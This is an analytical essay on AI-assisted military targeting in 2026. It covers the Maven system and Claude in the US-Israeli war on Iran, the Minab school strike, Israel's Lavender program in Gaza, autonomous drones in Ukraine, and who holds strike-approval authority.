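The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces chose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir developed from Project Maven. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) explains that the software was used to sort drone footage in 2017. It now combines radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications in one picture, finds the friendly unit best placed to strike, and proposes a weapon and a line of attack. In late 2024 the military added Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Commanders could then ask for a ranked list of targets such as missile batteries, and get a new list within minutes of the first damage reports.

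In Maven, identifying a target and approving an attack on it are separate steps. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how the software moves possible targets into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider, according to a CNN report on ABC 17 News. In effect, staff use the software to refer each target to someone more senior. Stanley told a Palantir conference that this had replaced eight or nine separate systems. The approver now receives a request with the weapon and attack plan already attached, so approving it takes much less effort. It is not publicly known whether the software checks that the person approving a strike has the authority to do so.

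The Ukrainian news site Hvylya, summarising an article in The Economist, describes the roles in an American strike cell. A specialist called a weaponeer matches munitions to targets. Lawyers review the choices, but their advice does not bind the commander, who is therefore the approval authority. Other staff assemble the results into a plan and turn it into orders for aircraft, looking two days ahead. The public accounts do not give the commander's rank or explain which targets had to be referred to a higher level.

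Newswav reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Deptula, the retired general who favours faster attacks, is quoted in Task & Purpose drawing a "critical distinction" between AI that supports the process of attacking a target and AI that controls it. Both statements leave open how senior the person approving a strike must be and how long that person must take to decide.

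The military's permission to use Claude in the attack on Iran was in doubt. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) notes that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it only hours earlier, after a dispute with Anthropic. Central Command reportedly used it anyway for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, because removing it from the Pentagon's systems would take months. Forces may come to depend on a tool that their government later wants to withdraw.

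### More than 1,000 targets in a day

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That figure may include Israeli strikes. The Pentagon claimed 5,000 targets in the first ten days, according to Just Security, and the White House claimed more than 13,000 in the first 38. Subtracting each total from the next gives a rough picture of the pace:

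| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | About 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Days 2 to 10 | About 4,000 | 440 | About 3 minutes |
| Days 11 to 38 | About 8,000 | 290 | 5 minutes |

Military bases and radar sites rarely move, so staff can prepare attacks on them long in advance, and an interval of 86 seconds between strikes does not mean that a commander had only 86 seconds to decide on each one. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours. Seven people working without a break could just about do that in a day, and one person working eight hours a day could do it in the three weeks before a planned war. The later figures probably include more decisions made during the fighting. At 290 targets a day, ten-minute reviews would take six people working eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could manage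 if it chose to.

The pace alone is therefore weak evidence of careless approval. Nobody has published how long commanders spent on each target, how many they rejected or how many they sent back for another look. The rejection rate would be especially useful. If commanders approved 999 targets out of 1,000, either the analysts below them did excellent work or approval had become a formality. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval will become a formality because people trust the machine.

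At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses testified that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

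Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the military was using these systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible. He thought leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. This is an argument for involving senior people in deciding whether the campaign needs another thousand targets at all, because operators can't make that decision and approving targets one at a time doesn't settle it.

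Defence officials may be unable to establish what part AI played in a decision, even when Congress or journalists ask. In February 2024, US forces carried out dozens of strikes in Iraq and Syria, and later acknowledged that AI had helped. When people asked about civilian deaths in Iraq, the defence department replied that it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press.

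### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, while American news organisations have generally reported at least 120 children killed. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. According to Savage's New York Times article *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran*, the Iranians fenced it off between 2013 and 2016 and turned it into a school.

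Within two weeks, anonymous officials told reporters that the United States had probably caused the deaths through an intelligence error on its target list (The Washington Post, 2026). The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report on the investigators' findings, later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and written a note, but that the people choosing targets never saw it, partly because the military's systems did not share data. The failure resembles the one on the Vincennes, where a nearby crew's doubts never reached the superior who agreed to the attack.

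CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the targeting databases that information on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. The sources said the commanders then approved strikes, including the one that hit the school in Minab. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that two of the sources cited "expediency" in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as alerts in the Pentagon's own target-development platform that repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old information.

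If this is accurate, the approval procedure failed even though the software flagged the doubt and the decision reached people senior enough to act on it. Unlike the task force commander in the Vincennes case, who had only the ship's mistaken report, these commanders had a warning that the report might be wrong. They may also have dealt with the warnings in one general decision covering many targets, in which case perhaps nobody with authority considered this building separately.

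Another layer of approval would probably not have helped, because the people at the top were the ones in a hurry. A better safeguard might have been a warning that the approving commander could not clear until an analyst outside the strike cell had looked at a recent image. Surprise mattered on the first day of the war, but waiting would have done little harm in this case because the target was a building and would still have been there the next day.

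### Whether AI caused the mistake

Officials blamed human error and told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* came to the same conclusion from its own sources. Klare, however, describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that someone had added the school to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarised that review in a partisan newsletter, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only the last of these causes.

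The accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. A program can rank the entries in a database correctly and still put a school near the top if the database lists it as a naval building. The original error would then be human, and the software would have helped to move it quickly past people who might have caught it. Better image recognition would not necessarily solve this, because the building in Minab was really there but its use had changed. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent, but those figures are too old to describe the current system.

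Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was to blame, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Each company has an interest in its answer, but Amodei's is plausible because a supplier may know what its model can do without seeing a classified target list. Only the military is likely to hold records that could show whether either company's software contributed.

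### What the Pentagon has not published

Military analysts finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the US was responsible. The third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the available intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike and suspected that leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment. A US official told CNN instead that an independent investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage.

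That general submitted findings in April. On 19 May, Cooper told lawmakers that the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, about two dozen Democratic senators renewed the pressure by demanding an unclassified account (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The official who spoke to CNN attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

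The public does not know who approved the strike or what rank that person held. It is also unclear whether the alerts appeared on the approver's own screen or only on subordinates' screens, and whether any rule required someone more senior to decide before anyone could bypass the alerts. According to Cohen, Central Command has let only a handful of officers see what the people involved told investigators. This could harm crews still flying missions over Iran, because they cannot learn which warnings their commanders should have heeded.

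On 26 May, Cooper sent his forces a memo reminding them of their duty to distinguish fighters from civilians "at every echelon", from the campaign plan to the individual tactical decision. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reported that his spokesman called it a general reminder. The memo makes everyone responsible for judgement, but the quoted passages do not cover what a junior analyst should do when a senior commander dismisses a warning.

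### Gaza and the number of deaths an officer may accept

The most specific public claims about the rank needed to approve strikes come from Israel's war in Gaza. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking Israeli officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, far more than they could usually accept before. If the report is right, the order removed referrals by raising the limit on how many civilians these officers could put at risk.

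In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program the military used to choose targets by marking people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said that early in the war in Gaza, the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

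The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had acted lawfully.

Later articles are sometimes unclear about who made these claims. Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, writes that the Israel Defense Forces told journalists it had not vetted Lavender's lists thoroughly. In fact, anonymous officers made that claim, and the military disputed it. Just Security refers more carefully to reports that operators often treated the program's recommendations as if they were human decisions. The six officers could describe their own work, but their accounts cannot establish how the whole force worked. The military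 could answer that question by publishing its orders and approval records, but it has not.

Even so, the two sets of claims are worrying together. A high limit on civilian deaths leaves more decisions with the officer at the desk, and a 20-second check gives that officer little chance to notice an unusual case and a reason to refer it. Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told Gault that software now creates targets faster and forces attack them sooner, which makes him doubt how much human control remains.

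### Choosing an area in Ukraine

In Ukraine, some people appear to have made the decisive choice before launch and then let the weapon find its own targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Ars Technica described the attack as a one-time test.

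Whoever chose the field and ordered the launch held the authority in this case, but that person's rank is not public. After launch, nobody decided separately whether to attack each soldier, so there were no such decisions to refer to a superior. A superior could usefully decide only whether the area was safe to treat in this way, and for how long. Kokhanovskyy's remark suggests that this decision matters a great deal. The law of armed conflict protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a drone that attacks everyone in a field could easily kill them.

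He also has a product to promote, and other manufacturers describe a more cautious practice. Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* reports that every Ukrainian drone company the outlet spoke to said it always left the final decision to a person. One interviewee said that automatic targeting found less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. Companies can describe how they design a drone, but a unit at the front may modify it or use it differently.

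In the clearest reported case of civilian deaths, a Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that Russian operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. A forensic examination found that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

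Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators chose a category of target and not a victim, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for the deaths. Gault goes further, citing the same New York Times report for the claim that Russian drones are deciding which humans to kill. The details support a narrower claim. If the operators chose those particular tanks as the target, the drone only had to reach them, and the people died because it hit an obstacle on the way. If the operators told it to look for any propane tank in the area, they left much more of the decision to the drone. The public description is not precise enough to show which happened.

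Either way, whoever approved the mission had to judge beforehand whether a self-steering drone should fly into a built-up area towards tanks of explosive gas. A person watching live video might have turned it away from the building. But one of the main reasons for building drones like this is that jamming can cut the video link, so requiring a link would often mean not flying the mission.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz fears that commanders could escape blame for what a weapon does once it is out of contact, because criminal law usually requires intent. Others hold that the people who launch a weapon remain responsible for it and for taking precautions. On the second view, officers have a strong reason to record who approved the area, the target and the time limit. If a drone was jammed in flight, those records may be all an investigator has, since nobody can verify what it detected. The talks in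 Geneva have not yet produced rules requiring such records.

### Lower approval levels in the United States

Since 2025, the Trump administration has moved decisions about lethal force down the chain of command. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Hegseth had loosened the limits on commanders who order air strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security officials who said that the administration had lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened the categories of people and objects that forces may attack. The order remains unpublished, so it is unclear which ranks gained authority and for which weapons.

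Hegseth has eagerly publicized the change. Four days into the Iran war, he said that US forces had "maximum authorities granted personally by the president and yours truly", and that their ROE were meant to unleash American power. His statement could mean that junior commanders may approve more strikes, that all forces may attack more kinds of target, or both. Savage noticed that Hegseth's tone softened as evidence about the school emerged. By the second week, Hegseth was stressing precautions to protect civilians.

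The case for lower approval levels rests on speed and the safety of soldiers. In a 2024 memoir, Hegseth, a former infantry officer, complained that strict conditions for opening fire had put his platoon in greater danger. A supporter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US* favored constraining the fighter as little as possible. This argument is serious for a platoon under fire but much weaker for a missile aimed at a building from hundreds of miles away, because no American is in danger while a second person checks the address.

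Opponents answer that mistakes lose wars. Mark Hertling, a retired three-star general, told Savage that indiscriminate bombing would turn the Iranian population against the United States and destroy any chance of a favourable change of government. For this reason, American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan used rules stricter than the law required.

Much of this dispute conflates who may approve an attack with how sure that person must be. The Pentagon's law of war manual lets policymakers set a stricter standard for identifying targets than the law requires. A government could let a battalion commander approve strikes but insist on an image taken that week, or it could reserve every strike for a four-star officer who accepts a picture from 2013. The reported events in Minab look more like the second arrangement, since senior commanders made the decision using old information.

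Lower approval levels also make commanders depend more on the staff who advise them, and the administration has cut those staff. Hvylya, citing The Economist, reports that Hegseth removed 90 per cent of the Pentagon's staff who assess civilian harm and cut Central Command's team to a third of its former size. The heaviest losses were among planners and people inside strike cells who notice when conditions around a target have changed, and who are most likely to tell a commander that a case needs another look. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

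Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and that the backlash may lead him to restore part of it. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths. Some of these officials may have had a personal stake in the programme, which the administration closed. But their claim is credible for Minab in particular, because the programme called for up-to-date mapping of civilians' locations before an attack.

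### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November set the timetable. The department plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October. Creating a full combatant command also requires legislation.

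The "authorities" in the memo concern buying equipment and organising forces. Officials were to discuss them with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has. The approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The memo, as reported, does not cover ROE, the approval of strikes or the level of command that may give a drone a new task.

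The new command could still influence those decisions in two indirect ways, though neither would let it authorise an attack. The memo sets a deadline for directing the armed services on career fields for robotics, so the command may help determine what operators learn about the limits of their authority. Regional commanders also currently have no obvious place to ask whether a drone is approved for an unusual use, and the command might take on that role.

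The new command's authority over ROE depends largely on whether it fights or mainly supplies other commands. US rules let combatant commanders approve some supplemental measures, so a four-star officer with their own forces might gain that power over those forces' operations. If the command only provides drones and trained crews to Central Command, the operators will work under Central Command's ROE. A crew that wanted to follow a target beyond its assigned area would then have to ask the regional commander, however much the new headquarters knew about the drone.
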